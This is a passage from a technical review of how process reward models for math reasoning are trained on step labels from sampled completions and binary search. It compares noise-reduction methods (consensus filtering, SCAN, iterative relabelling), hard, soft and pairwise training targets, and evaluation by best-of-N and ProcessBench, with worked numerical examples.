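| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.665 | 0.693 | 0.671 | 0.729 |
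| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 0.682 | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.631 | 0.667 | 0.549 | 0.680 |

F1 rose for all seven completers, by 3.3 to 16.4 points, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 7.2 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge gave slightly higher accuracy for most completers but no consistent gain in F1.

The correction also seems to create new mistakes. It can only change a step's label from "correct" to "wrong", and the figures fit this only if F1 measures how well the labels find wrong steps. On that reading, the results for the general 7-billion-parameter completer imply that wrong steps labelled as wrong rose from about 21% of all steps to 35%. The share of mislabelled steps fell by only 7 points, so the correction must also have relabelled some sound steps as wrong, about 6% of all steps. Xie and colleagues describe the method as a high-precision filter,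 but by this estimate about one in three of its changes was a mistake. The judge may sometimes mistake a routine check for a correction.

Checking for corrections adds one call to the judge for each successful completion. A run could avoid most of these calls by stopping at the first success that doesn't involve a correction, since one is enough under the usual rule.

### Keeping only the solutions that two methods agree on

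Consensus filtering discards solutions whose labels look doubtful rather than changing the labels. Zhang's group located the first error in each solution with eight completions per step, then used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check each step. The group kept a solution only if both methods gave the same position for the first error. This retained about 40% of a dataset of 860,000 examples and half of a larger one of three million.

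Two methods that make different kinds of mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong step by accident. The completions depend on what a model can do after the step, while the judge evaluates the step itself. Binary search also can't detect a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer, but if the judge does, the two methods disagree and the filter removes the solution.

Zhao and colleagues use a more demanding judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B. For each step, it writes an analysis and a short program to check the step, and receives the program's output before giving its verdict. If the verdict on any step differs from the label based on completions, they discard the whole solution. This filter removed about 51% of the data.

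*Athena* replaces the judge with a second completer and keeps only the labels on which the two completers agree. On its small test sample, combining two completers of similar strength raised label accuracy by almost two points, and the best pair, one weak and one strong, reached 95.2%. A weak completer rarely repairs errors and a strong one rarely fails from a correct prefix, so requiring agreement helps filter out the main kind of labelling error each makes.

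Suppose the weak completer fails from 40% of sound prefixes and passes 5% of flawed ones, while the strong one fails from 2% and passes 40%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 60% of prefixes. Among those, 1.3% of the sound prefixes and 3.4% of the flawed ones have the wrong label. Real completers make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

Filtering changes the verifier's training data. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 93% of error-free solutions but found the exact first error in only 46% of flawed ones. Used as a judge, it would probably keep most sound solutions and discard more than half of the flawed ones. It would be more likely to discard those with subtle errors, which a verifier most needs to learn, so the errors that remain are likely to be easy to see.

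Zhang and colleagues also found that a verifier trained on the filtered data was about as good as one trained on all 860,000 of the judge's labels. Filtering with the completions therefore made the training set smaller but did not clearly improve the verifier.

### Softening the labels just before the presumed error

SCAN, from Ding and colleagues, keeps doubtful labels but makes them less certain. It is based on the group's finding that, on questions the completer usually solves, the labelled error tends to fall a step or two after the real one. The steps just before the labelled error are therefore the most likely to have false positive labels.

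Let c be the Monte Carlo estimate at a step and S the completer's success rate on the bare question. SCAN finds the first step where c is 0 and treats it as the presumed error. For that step and the d steps before it, the label is

min(c / S, 1)

Earlier steps keep the label 1. SCAN uses the same ratio as EpicPRM, but as a soft label instead of comparing it with a threshold.

Suppose S is 0.6 for the rectangle question, and the completer sometimes repairs the slip in step 5. None of its completions succeeds from step 7, so a scan places the error there, two steps late. With d = 2, the labels are:

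| Step | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Usual label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SCAN label | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0 |

The correct labels for steps 5 and 6 are 0, and the softened labels are much closer to 0 than the usual ones. If the scan had correctly stopped at step 5, step 4 would have kept its full label, because 0.75 / 0.6 is more than 1. Dividing by S also makes labels from different completers comparable. A strong completer that falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and a weak one that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 both give a label of 0.5.

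SCAN handles false negatives differently, by leaving out questions that the completer rarely solves. This requires a good estimate of S, which SCAN gets with almost no extra computation from the 64 or 128 solutions it samples per question. Labelling 197,000 solutions took about 375 GPU-hours. Ding's group chose d = 2 because it produced better verifiers than d = 0 (ordinary hard labels) or a d that covers the whole solution (soft labels throughout).

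On ProcessBench, SCAN reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of this gain probably comes from dropping hard questions, where most of the early labels were. The paper doesn't separate this effect from that of softening the labels, or explain when a softened label counts as wrong.

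### Letting the verifier revise its own labels

After discounting corrected completions, Xie and colleagues use the verifier itself to look for remaining mistakes, especially false negatives. They call this noise-aware iterative training:

1. Train a verifier on the current labels.
2. Score every training step with it.
3. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold δ, replace the label with the score.
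4. Train again on the new labels.

They do this three times, with δ at 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1. Each round requires a scoring pass and another training run, but no new completions.

Suppose a sound step is wrongly labelled 0. The first verifier scores it 0.55, which is far enough from 0 that the label changes to 0.55. The next two verifiers score it 0.8 and 0.93, and each time the gap is again large enough to change the label. After three rounds the label is nearly right. But if the step were flawed and the verifiers wrongly gave it the same scores, those rounds would raise a correct label of 0 to 0.93. In the last round, a label of 1 is kept only if the verifier scores the step at least 0.9, so many of the final labels may just be the verifier's scores.

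Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that few wrong labels remain after the first correction, so a strong disagreement more likely means a bad label than a bad prediction. Their own measurements make that doubtful, because with the completer and judge they used to build the training data, 31% of labels still disagreed with human ones on the PRM800K test.

The method can still work with that much noise if the mistakes are random, because a verifier learns the general pattern and its predictions differ from the wrong labels. Systematic mistakes are harder to fix. If the completer always repairs a certain kind of slip, that slip is consistently labelled as correct in the training data. The verifier learns to label it as correct too, so the wrong labels stay in place.

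The verifiers improved with each round when Xie's group tested them against human labels, so the process evidently didn't just reinforce its own errors. The group didn't measure the accuracy of the revised labels, though. Its base-3 conversion example is also weak evidence for iterative training, which the group credits with correcting the step's low score. The score had already risen from 40 to 91 when the group discounted corrected completions, and it ended at 89 after iterative training.

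A more cautious version would use disagreements only to decide which prefixes to test again. New completions or a human reader could then settle each case, so the verifier would never supply its own labels.

### Which remedies fit into a binary search

A binary search tests only a few prefixes, so it can't use a remedy that needs a success rate for every step:

| Remedy | What it needs | Fits into a binary search? |
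|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the bare question | The tested prefix and the question | Yes |
| Ratio to the previous step | Success rates at every step | No |
| Selecting solutions by success rate | Success rates at every step labelled correct | No |
| Repeated tests | The tested prefix | Yes |
| Discounting corrections | Successful completions from the tested prefix | Yes, with a different question for the judge |
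| Consensus with a judge | The position of the first error | Yes |
| SCAN | Success rates at the two steps before the presumed error | Yes, with at most one more test |
| Revision by the verifier | The labels | Yes |

The ratio to the previous step fails because it does not reflect errors in earlier steps. If step 6 neither raises nor lowers the success rate, its ratio is 1, even if step 5 contains an error, and the search would skip the first half. With the ratio to the bare question, a pass suggests that all the steps so far are sound, although the success rate may cross this higher threshold more than once.

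Discounting corrections has to work differently in a binary search, because Xie's judge checks only for corrections to the step under test. When the search tests step 6 of the rectangle solution, a completion that fixes the slip in step 5 would still count as a success. The judge should instead check for corrections to any step in the prefix.

SCAN adds little work to Luo and colleagues' binary search, which normally ends with a test on each side of the presumed error. The step just before the presumed error therefore already has an estimate, and only the step before that may need a new test. However, a two-step window suits a scan, and a binary search would need a wider window, and therefore more tests, because it can place late labels further from the true error.

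Consensus filtering could also reduce the number of completions the search needs. If every prefix after a failing one also fails, the search returns step 5 exactly when prefix 4 succeeds and prefix 5 fails. The pipeline could first get the judge's choice of step, then test only the prefix ending at that step and the one before it. With eight completions per test, this takes at most 16 completions for a solution of any length, compared with 32 for an ordinary search over 16 steps. If either test contradicts the judge, the pipeline can discard the solution, or use the result as a new bound and search the remaining steps.

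## Training the verifier on the labels

A binary search returns the position of the first error. A verifier trains on prefixes paired with labels, so the next step is to convert that position into such pairs.

### From one search to training examples

In the eight-step solution, the search tested steps 4, 6 and 7 and placed the first error at step 7. Steps 1 to 6 each become a training example with the label 1, and step 7 becomes one with the label 0. In each example, the verifier sees the question and the solution up to and including the labelled step. Zhang and colleagues drop everything after the error because they worry that those steps would confuse the model. Sun and colleagues describe the usual practice as marking the later steps wrong too.

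| Prefix ends at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, later steps dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Hard labels, later steps marked wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo estimates from the search | – | – | – | 0.25 | – | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| OmegaPRM's rule, with soft labels | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | – |

The third row shows a cost of searching. Hard labels for untested steps follow from the position of the error, but soft labels don't.

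The last row comes from Luo and colleagues' rule that only an edge covering a single step can become a training example. Their search adds three edges to the tree, from the question to step 4, from step 4 to step 6, and from step 6 to step 7, so only step 7 qualifies. They don't explain the rule, but the likely reason is that the verifier will later score one step at a time, and the 0.25 at the end of the first edge applies to four steps together. A verifier that reads the whole prefix could also use the estimates at steps 4 and 6.

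These choices also affect the balance between correct and wrong examples. If the first error is equally likely to be at any of the eight steps, an average of 3.5 correct steps come before it. The share of examples labelled correct is then 78% if the steps after the error are dropped, or 44% if they are marked wrong. Solutions with right answers raise both shares, since all their steps count as correct. EpicPRM's 50,000 labelled steps are about half correct and half wrong. Sun's group drew them from a mix of two correct and six wrong solutions per question.

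Luo's group says that OmegaPRM balances correct and wrong examples, but gives no ratio. The single-step rule would help balance them. Every search ends with one wrong single-step edge and adds a correct one only if its last test succeeds. In an eight-step solution, the last test succeeds when the first error is at an even-numbered step, so the rule yields about one correct example for every two wrong ones.

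Anyone implementing soft labels should also check which estimate goes with which step. Luo's formula uses the estimate for the prefix before the step, which would give step 7 a label of 0.5. The paper's worked example uses the estimate after the step, which is 0, and this is surely what the group meant.

### The model and its loss

The verifier usually starts as a language model that is already good at mathematics. Such a model ends in a layer that scores every possible next token. Zhang and colleagues replace that layer with two linear layers that output a single number, and read the number at the last token of each step. *MM-PRM* keeps the original layer, puts a marker after each step, and compares the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" at the marker:

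p = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

With scores of 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", p is 0.88.

Since the model reads from left to right, its score at the end of step 4 can't depend on step 5. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* points out that this suits a verifier that has to judge unfinished solutions. It also lets one pass over a solution score all eight prefixes. Sun and colleagues feed in each prefix separately, because when a search calls the verifier partway through a solution, the later steps haven't been written yet. For a left-to-right model, this takes more passes but bases each score on the same steps.

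Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over the labelled steps:

L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is the label and p is the verifier's score. At step 7, where y is 0, the loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.1 and 2.30 for a score of 0.9. The papers on OmegaPRM and EpicPRM both print this formula without its minus sign. Minimising that version would push every score away from its label.

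When similar prefixes have different labels, the loss is lowest if p equals their average label, so a verifier trained this way learns to predict that average. What the average represents depends on which kind of label is used.

The learning rate must be chosen carefully, because the model is moving from writing solutions to judging them. In the MM-PRM experiments, accuracy peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁶, about a tenth of the typical rate for fine-tuning a model to write, and fell sharply at higher rates. Xie and colleagues used a similar rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for their 7-billion-parameter verifier.

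### Hard, soft and pairwise targets

Luo and colleagues compared three training targets. Two of them give each step its own label, where MC is the Monte Carlo estimate after the step:

hard: y = 1 if MC > 0, otherwise 0

soft: y = MC

The pairwise target compares two possible next steps from the same prefix. A tree contains many such pairs, but a plain search rarely provides them because it follows one solution. The verifier scores each step, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that the first step is better. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is also common in training on human preferences.

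The target probability comes from the two estimates, p and q. Imagine sampling one completion after each step:

1. The first succeeds and the second fails with probability p(1 − q). The first step wins.
2. The first fails and the second succeeds with probability (1 − p)q. The second step wins.
3. Both succeed or both fail with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Each step gets half of this.

The first step's total is

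p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½(1 + p − q)

If seven of eight completions succeed after one step and two of eight succeed after the other, p is 0.875 and q is 0.25. The target is then ½ × (1 + 0.875 − 0.25), or about 0.81, for the step with seven successes and about 0.19 for the other.

Luo's group uses this formula only when both estimates are positive. It calls the case where one is zero straightforward, which presumably means a target of 1 for the other step. A single lucky completion can therefore change the target a great deal. With p at 0.25, the target is 1 if q is 0, but 0.56 if q is 0.125.

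The pairwise target also depends only on the difference between the estimates. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 give the same target as 0.3 and 0.1, so the verifier learns which step is better but not whether either is acceptable. This puts it at a disadvantage in any test where it must judge a single step.

### Why the experiments disagree

On a small set of steps from MATH test problems, Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave the most accurate verifier, at 70.1%, compared with 64.2% for pairwise training and 63.3% for hard labels. They do not report how many steps the set contained, or who or what labelled them. The seven-point gap between soft and hard labels could easily be chance with 200 steps, but not with 2,000. If the labels came from completions, the test measured how well a verifier predicts the completer's results, which would give soft labels an advantage.

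*MM-PRM*, the other system that uses binary search and a tree, provides evidence for soft labels from a different test. Its verifiers chose among 16 solutions to each of 500 school problems. When each solution was scored by the average of its step scores, the verifier trained on soft labels chose a correct answer 43.0% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the one trained on hard labels. The gap almost vanished (37.4% against 36.8%) when the lowest step score was used instead.

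Half of the MM-PRM training problems are multiple-choice, where a flawed prefix often passes the test through a lucky guess. The prefix then gets a hard label of 1, while its soft label would be around 0.25 with four options. So the result may be due more to guessing than to a general property of soft labels.

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with per-step labelling. In their first trial, a verifier trained on hard labels and one trained on soft labels both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, and the hard-label verifier was about one point better at choosing among eight solutions. They again found no significant difference with a larger set of three million examples. After they kept only the half on which the completions and an LLM judge agreed, the hard-label verifier did clearly better in both tests.

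They suggest that noise had hidden the difference before filtering. They also object to soft labels because a step is either correct or not, and a label below 1 on a correct step blurs that distinction. They add that eight completions give only a crude estimate.

There is a more specific explanation, which comes from looking at where each label is wrong:

| | Monte Carlo estimate | Correct label | Hard label | Soft label |
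|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step, hard question | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Error that one completion repairs | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Sound step, no completion succeeds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Soft labels do worse on the cases in the first row, and hard labels do worse on those in the second. In unfiltered data, the two weaknesses can roughly cancel out. Filtering with the judge removes many cases of the second kind, because the judge places the error at an earlier step than the completions do. Cases of the first kind remain, so soft labels keep their main weakness. SCAN's mix of soft and hard labels follows the same logic.

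Zhang's group describes training with cross-entropy loss on hard labels and mean squared error on soft labels, so some of the advantage in their comparison could come from the loss. But the comparison is still better evidence about recognising wrong steps than Luo's, because ProcessBench uses human labels and Luo's test set is undescribed.

Some arguments for soft labels are weaker than the results. MM-PRM argues that a threshold misrepresents sound steps on difficult problems, where estimates are low. But its hard label is 1 for any estimate above zero, so a sound step with an estimate of 0.125 gets the right hard label, while its soft label is too low. Ma and colleagues argue that estimates near 0.5 are uncertain and have a weaker influence on training. Their influence is weaker only while the verifier's own score is near 0.5. If the verifier gives a step 0.9, a label of 0.5 pulls the score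 down more strongly than a label of 1 would pull it up. An estimate near 0.5 can also be reliable, since 16 successes in 32 completions is fairly precise evidence of a success rate near one half.

With binary search, hard labels have the practical advantage of covering every step up to the error. Soft labels make most sense for the few prefixes tested in an unfiltered run, particularly if guessing or repairs are common.

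### What the score comes to mean

A verifier trained on soft labels learns the average success rate of similar prefixes. Ding and colleagues describe this as the completer's potential to reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is correct. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts future success is called a value model. Zhang and colleagues argue that labelling by completions brings the value model's goal into a PRM.

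Researchers disagree on whether a PRM should estimate the success probability of a prefix or judge the correctness of a step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines the quality of a step as the success probability of its prefix. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also defines that probability relative to the particular model that completes the prefix. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that both definitions are in use and chooses step correctness. Jia and colleagues also choose correctness, so the first prefix that the verifier flags is where it predicts the solution went wrong.

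Hard labels don't settle the matter, although they look like verdicts on correctness. A verifier trained on them learns the average hard label, which is the chance that at least one of k completions succeeds:

| Success rate | Soft target | Average hard label, k = 8 | Average hard label, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
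| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A verifier trained on hard labels still predicts the completer's success, but its scores exaggerate differences between success rates near zero and compress differences between higher ones. The scores also depend on k, the number of completions, so two teams with the same completer but different values of k would train their verifiers towards different scores for the same prefix.

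Binary search changes the meaning of the labels again, because untested prefixes take their labels from later ones. Suppose the success rate is 0.1 after step 1 and 0.25 after step 4, and both steps are sound. With eight completions per test, per-step labelling would mark step 1 correct 57% of the time. A search that starts at step 4 would mark it correct at least 90% of the time, since one success there is enough. Search labels therefore reflect the correctness of early steps in hard questions more accurately than per-step labels do. But when the completer repairs an error and reaches the right answer, the search marks every step in the tested prefix correct, including the wrong one.

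The example from Xie and colleagues, in which a solution treated 481 as prime, shows the difference. Their first verifier, trained on per-step hard labels, gave the mistaken step a score of 89 and the next step, which builds on the mistake, 87. The score fell to 62 only at the third step, where the solution added up the wrong factors. After the group corrected the labels and retrained the verifier, it scored the same three steps at 36, 41 and 29. One example proves little, but training on labels that mark the error too late would be expected to produce this two-step delay.

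The better meaning for the score depends on its use. Predicting the completer's chance of success makes sense when the score steers the completer itself as it writes, because an error it will certainly repair does little harm. The score should reflect correctness when it is used to show a reader where a proof goes wrong or to judge another model's work.

### Verifiers that accept plausible mistakes

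Even a verifier trained to judge correctness can accept too many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the verifier that Zhang's group trained on filtered labels, in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). On PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps, it accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones.

They attribute this partly to imbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, although most of the solutions fail. If a verifier trained with cross-entropy can't determine whether a step is right, its loss is lowest when it gives the step the average label, 0.73. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepts every such step, including the wrong ones. If the data were balanced, it would score these uncertain steps at 0.5.

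This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Qwen verifier was not trained on PRM800K, and the group doesn't report the balance of the data it used instead. Also, not every verifier is too generous. In the same comparison, a GenPRM model rejected 74% of wrong steps but accepted only 52% of correct ones.

The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of a correct and a wrong next step after the same prefix:

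L = −log σ(r_correct − r_wrong)

where r is the verifier's score for a step and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher, and the overall share of correct steps no longer matters because each pair has one of each.

PRM800K's human labels gave about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues brought the total to about 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations of an earlier prefix. In a correct version of the rectangle solution, "the width is 5" would count as wrong straight after step 3 because, although true, it comes too early. Training starts with pairs that the verifier already separates well and moves on to harder ones, leaving out those where it scores the wrong step higher.

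| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen verifier | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 examples with added steps | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The pairwise loss helped even with little data, while the added steps made little difference under the ordinary loss. PRISM lowered the average of the two error rates from 36.8% to 29.9%, which a stricter cutoff alone would not explain. But it rejects three times as many correct steps as the original. One reason may be that it was trained on true statements labelled as wrong, which could make a verifier penalize legitimate shortcuts.

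Agrawal's group defends this trade with a theorem about best-of-N. Suppose a verifier simply accepts or rejects whole solutions, a share c of which are correct, and the final choice is random among those it accepts. If it accepts every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones, then with many samples the choice is correct with probability

c / (c + (1 − c)α)

Suppose a fraction c = 0.3 of sampled solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these along with a fraction α = 0.2 of the wrong ones. An accepted solution is then correct with probability 0.68, and more sampling can't raise this. A verifier whose only error is rejecting some correct solutions has no such ceiling, because with enough samples it will eventually accept a correct one.

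The theorem treats each kind of mistake separately, but real verifiers make both. If the verifier in the example also rejects 30% of correct solutions, the ceiling falls from 0.68 to 0.60, so rejecting correct work can lower the ceiling as well as cause delay. PRISM's trade-off still looks favourable by this measure, because it accepts about a third fewer wrong steps and only 8% fewer correct ones.

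PRISM used human labels, but a search tree could supply similar pairs. After step 4 of the rectangle solution, seven completions reached 40 and one did not. If the failed completion went wrong in its first step, that step can be paired with the first step of a successful one, since the completer wrote both from the same point. Luo's group trained on pairs from its tree and got a less accurate verifier than with soft labels. However, its verifier started from a pretrained language model, while PRISM appears to start from a finished verifier that had already learned to score steps individually. A fairer test would use pairs from a search to refine a verifier already trained on single labels.

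## Testing the trained verifier

A trained verifier can pick a right answer from many attempts and show where a solution goes wrong. Researchers test the first ability with best-of-N or a weighted vote, and the second mostly with ProcessBench. The two kinds of test often rank verifiers differently.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the rectangle problem, and a verifier gives each solution one score between 0 and 1. The scores are made up:

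| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.75 | 4 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 40 (right) | 3 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 2.40 |
| 166.75 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A majority vote ignores the scores and returns 33.75. Best-of-8 returns the answer of the highest-scoring solution, 166.75, which comes from wrongly taking 26 as half the perimeter. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and returns 40.

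A single overrated solution can make best-of-N fail. A weighted vote is less sensitive to one bad score, because an answer's total is the number of solutions that reach it times their average score. If three solutions reach the answer 40 and four reach 33.75, 40 wins only if its average score is more than a third higher. So a verifier that gives right and wrong solutions similar scores rarely changes the outcome of the vote.

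Majority voting needs no verifier, so a verifier has to beat it to be worth using. Pass@N, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the N samples, is the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among them can reach.

A PRM scores each step, so the tester has to combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution. Common choices are their product, the lowest score, the average and the score of the last step.

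### Naming the first error

ProcessBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, has 3,400 expert-labelled solutions: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. A PRM scores each step, and its answer is the first step with a score below a threshold, usually 0.5.

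Suppose a PRM gives the eight steps of the flawed rectangle solution scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.20. The first score below 0.5 correctly identifies step 5 as the first wrong step. If step 5 had scored 0.60, the PRM would have picked step 6 and received no credit for this solution.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions) × (accuracy on sound solutions) / (sum of the two)

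If a verifier names the exact step in 6 of 10 flawed solutions and accepts 9 of 10 sound ones, its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.72. A verifier that accepts everything has accuracies of 0 and 1. Their ordinary average is 0.5, but their F1 is 0. (This is a different F1 from the one that Xie's group used to compare labels with human ones.)

Papers usually report the average F1 over the four problem sets, multiplied by 100. This average gives the 400 grade-school solutions the same weight as 1,000 Olympiad-level ones, which favours verifiers that do well on easy problems.

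Results also depend on the threshold. Some published PRMs use their own scoring scales, and for these Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K. A threshold chosen on easy problems like these may be wrong for hard ones, particularly if the scores reflect a completer's chance of success.

### What OmegaPRM's verifier added

OmegaPRM came out six months before ProcessBench. Apart from the small step-level test that compared their training targets, Luo and colleagues tested their verifier by how well it chose answers. Their headline result is that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500, the 500 held-out MATH problems, rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that rise came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a vote:

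| | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51 | 42.3 | 86.4 | 74.0 |
| Majority vote over 64 | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Weighted vote, Math-Shepherd data | 67.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| Weighted vote, Luo's own per-step labels | 67.2 | 55.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Weighted vote, PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
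| Weighted vote, OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

For Gemini Pro on MATH500, voting alone accounts for 16.2 points of the 18.4-point gain, and the verifier accounts for the other 2.2, or 11 of the 500 problems. For Gemma 2, voting accounts for 12.4 points and the verifier for 3.5.

The lead over PRM800K is even smaller, at nine problems for Gemini Pro and five for Gemma 2. Gaps of that size could easily change with a different set of 500 problems. But the OmegaPRM verifier came first in all four columns, which would be surprising if its labels were no better for this purpose.

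The comparison doesn't show that a binary-search label is more useful than a human one. Luo's group trained on 1.5 million of its own labels, while PRM800K has about 800,000. The human labels are also for solutions by GPT-4, whereas OmegaPRM's main completer was the same Gemini Pro model that was tested.

The group's own per-step labels also came from Gemini Pro, so that comparison is better matched. But per-step labelling had produced only 200,000 data points with the same amount of computing. If the verifier was trained on those 200,000, the result shows how the two methods compare for equal computing, but not which labels are more accurate.

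With few samples, almost all the verifiers beat the majority vote. As the number of samples grew, every verifier except OmegaPRM's gradually fell back to the level of the vote. The formula for the total shows why this can happen. When there are few samples, the vote counts are close and depend partly on luck, so small differences in score can decide the result. As more are added, the most common answer usually gains a clear lead that only a large difference in average score can overturn.

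### A smaller set from an adaptive search

Epic50k, the dataset that Sun and colleagues made with their adaptive binary search, has only 50,000 labelled steps. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on it, on PRM800K and on the Math-Shepherd data. The verifiers then chose one of 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, written by three models that had played no part in the labelling:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 9B | ProcessBench F1 |
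|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20.2 | 37.8 | 45.6 | – |
| Majority vote over 128 | 17.6 | 51.6 | 51.6 | – |
| Best-of-128, Math-Shepherd data | 34.6 | 48.8 | 55.8 | 26.6 |
| Best-of-128, PRM800K | 35.8 | 56.2 | 62.2 | 41.1 |
| Best-of-128, Epic50k | 38.0 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 35.5 |

The verifier trained on Epic50k chose solutions about as well as the one trained on PRM800K, using a sixteenth of the labels. Sun's group also trained verifiers on random subsets of PRM800K, which humans labelled, and tested them with Gemma 2 9B. These verifiers did better than the Epic50k one only when trained on more than 500,000 steps.

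On ProcessBench, however, the PRM800K verifier's average F1 was 5.6 points higher than the Epic50k verifier's. It scored much lower on GSM8K (34.0 against 55.6), perhaps because PRM800K has no grade-school problems, but it averaged 43.5 on the other three sets, compared with 28.8 for Epic50k. The human labels were therefore much better for training a verifier to find errors in competition problems, a difference that the best-of-128 results did not show.

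These results also show how much a verifier's value depends on the model that writes the solutions. Voting is much harder to beat when that model is strong. For Gemma 2 2B, voting was less accurate than a single attempt, and choosing with the Epic50k verifier was more than twice as accurate as voting. A weak model may sometimes reach the right answer, but not often enough for it to win a vote. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a similar advantage, with gains of up to 6.9 points over voting on 256 solutions from a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

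### Two tests, opposite orders

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared step labels from completions, an LLM judge and people. All the completion-based labels came from per-step labelling, not binary search. Every verifier started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which also wrote the eight solutions per problem for the best-of-8 test. The test covered seven sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
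|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Completions, Zhang's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, Zhang's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Majority vote, no verifier | – | 66.2 | – |

The Math-Shepherd verifier came last on both tests, and the other three ranked in opposite orders. Of those three, the completions verifier was the best at choosing solutions and the worst at finding errors, while the human-label verifier was the worst at choosing solutions and the best at finding errors.

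The three verifiers are within one point of each other on best-of-8 but 16 points apart on ProcessBench. None of them beat the majority vote on best-of-8. Read strictly, those scores show that the verifiers were about equally unhelpful with a strong model's solutions, and their order may be mostly noise.

Only the comparison between completions and the judge used the same solutions for both, and there the judge's labels were better for finding errors by 6.4 points. The human labels cover different solutions, all to MATH problems, and far fewer of them. That makes their lead on the Olympiad-level sets more impressive, but the lead could partly come from the choice of solutions, since Lightman's group had picked convincing wrong ones for labelling.

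The weakness of the completion-based labels showed on hard problems. Zhang's completion-trained verifier had the best F1 of all on GSM8K, at 74.0, but scored only 19.4 on OlympiadBench. There it located the first wrong step in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones, whereas the judge-trained verifier accepted 97.1%.

One would expect this from a verifier that has learned to predict the completer's success. On an Olympiad problem, a low score may correctly predict that the completer will fail and still be counted as wrong on ProcessBench. Labels from binary search might cause fewer of these errors, but checking that would need a comparison like Zhang's that includes them.

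### Why best-of-N flatters these verifiers

Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so it is a poor test of whether a verifier checks steps. It is a fair test for someone who only wants right answers.

One such solution to the rectangle problem wrongly gives the length as w − 3. The perimeter is then 4w − 6 = 26, so w is 8, the length is 5, and the area is 40. The mistake swaps the length and width, so the area is still correct.

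A verifier that checks steps should give this solution a low score. If the only alternative is a wrong answer with a subtler mistake, the verifier can choose that answer and lose a point on best-of-N, while a verifier that scores solutions only by whether the answer seems right will choose 40 and gain the point. The expert labels in ProcessBench show that solutions like this are common on hard problems.

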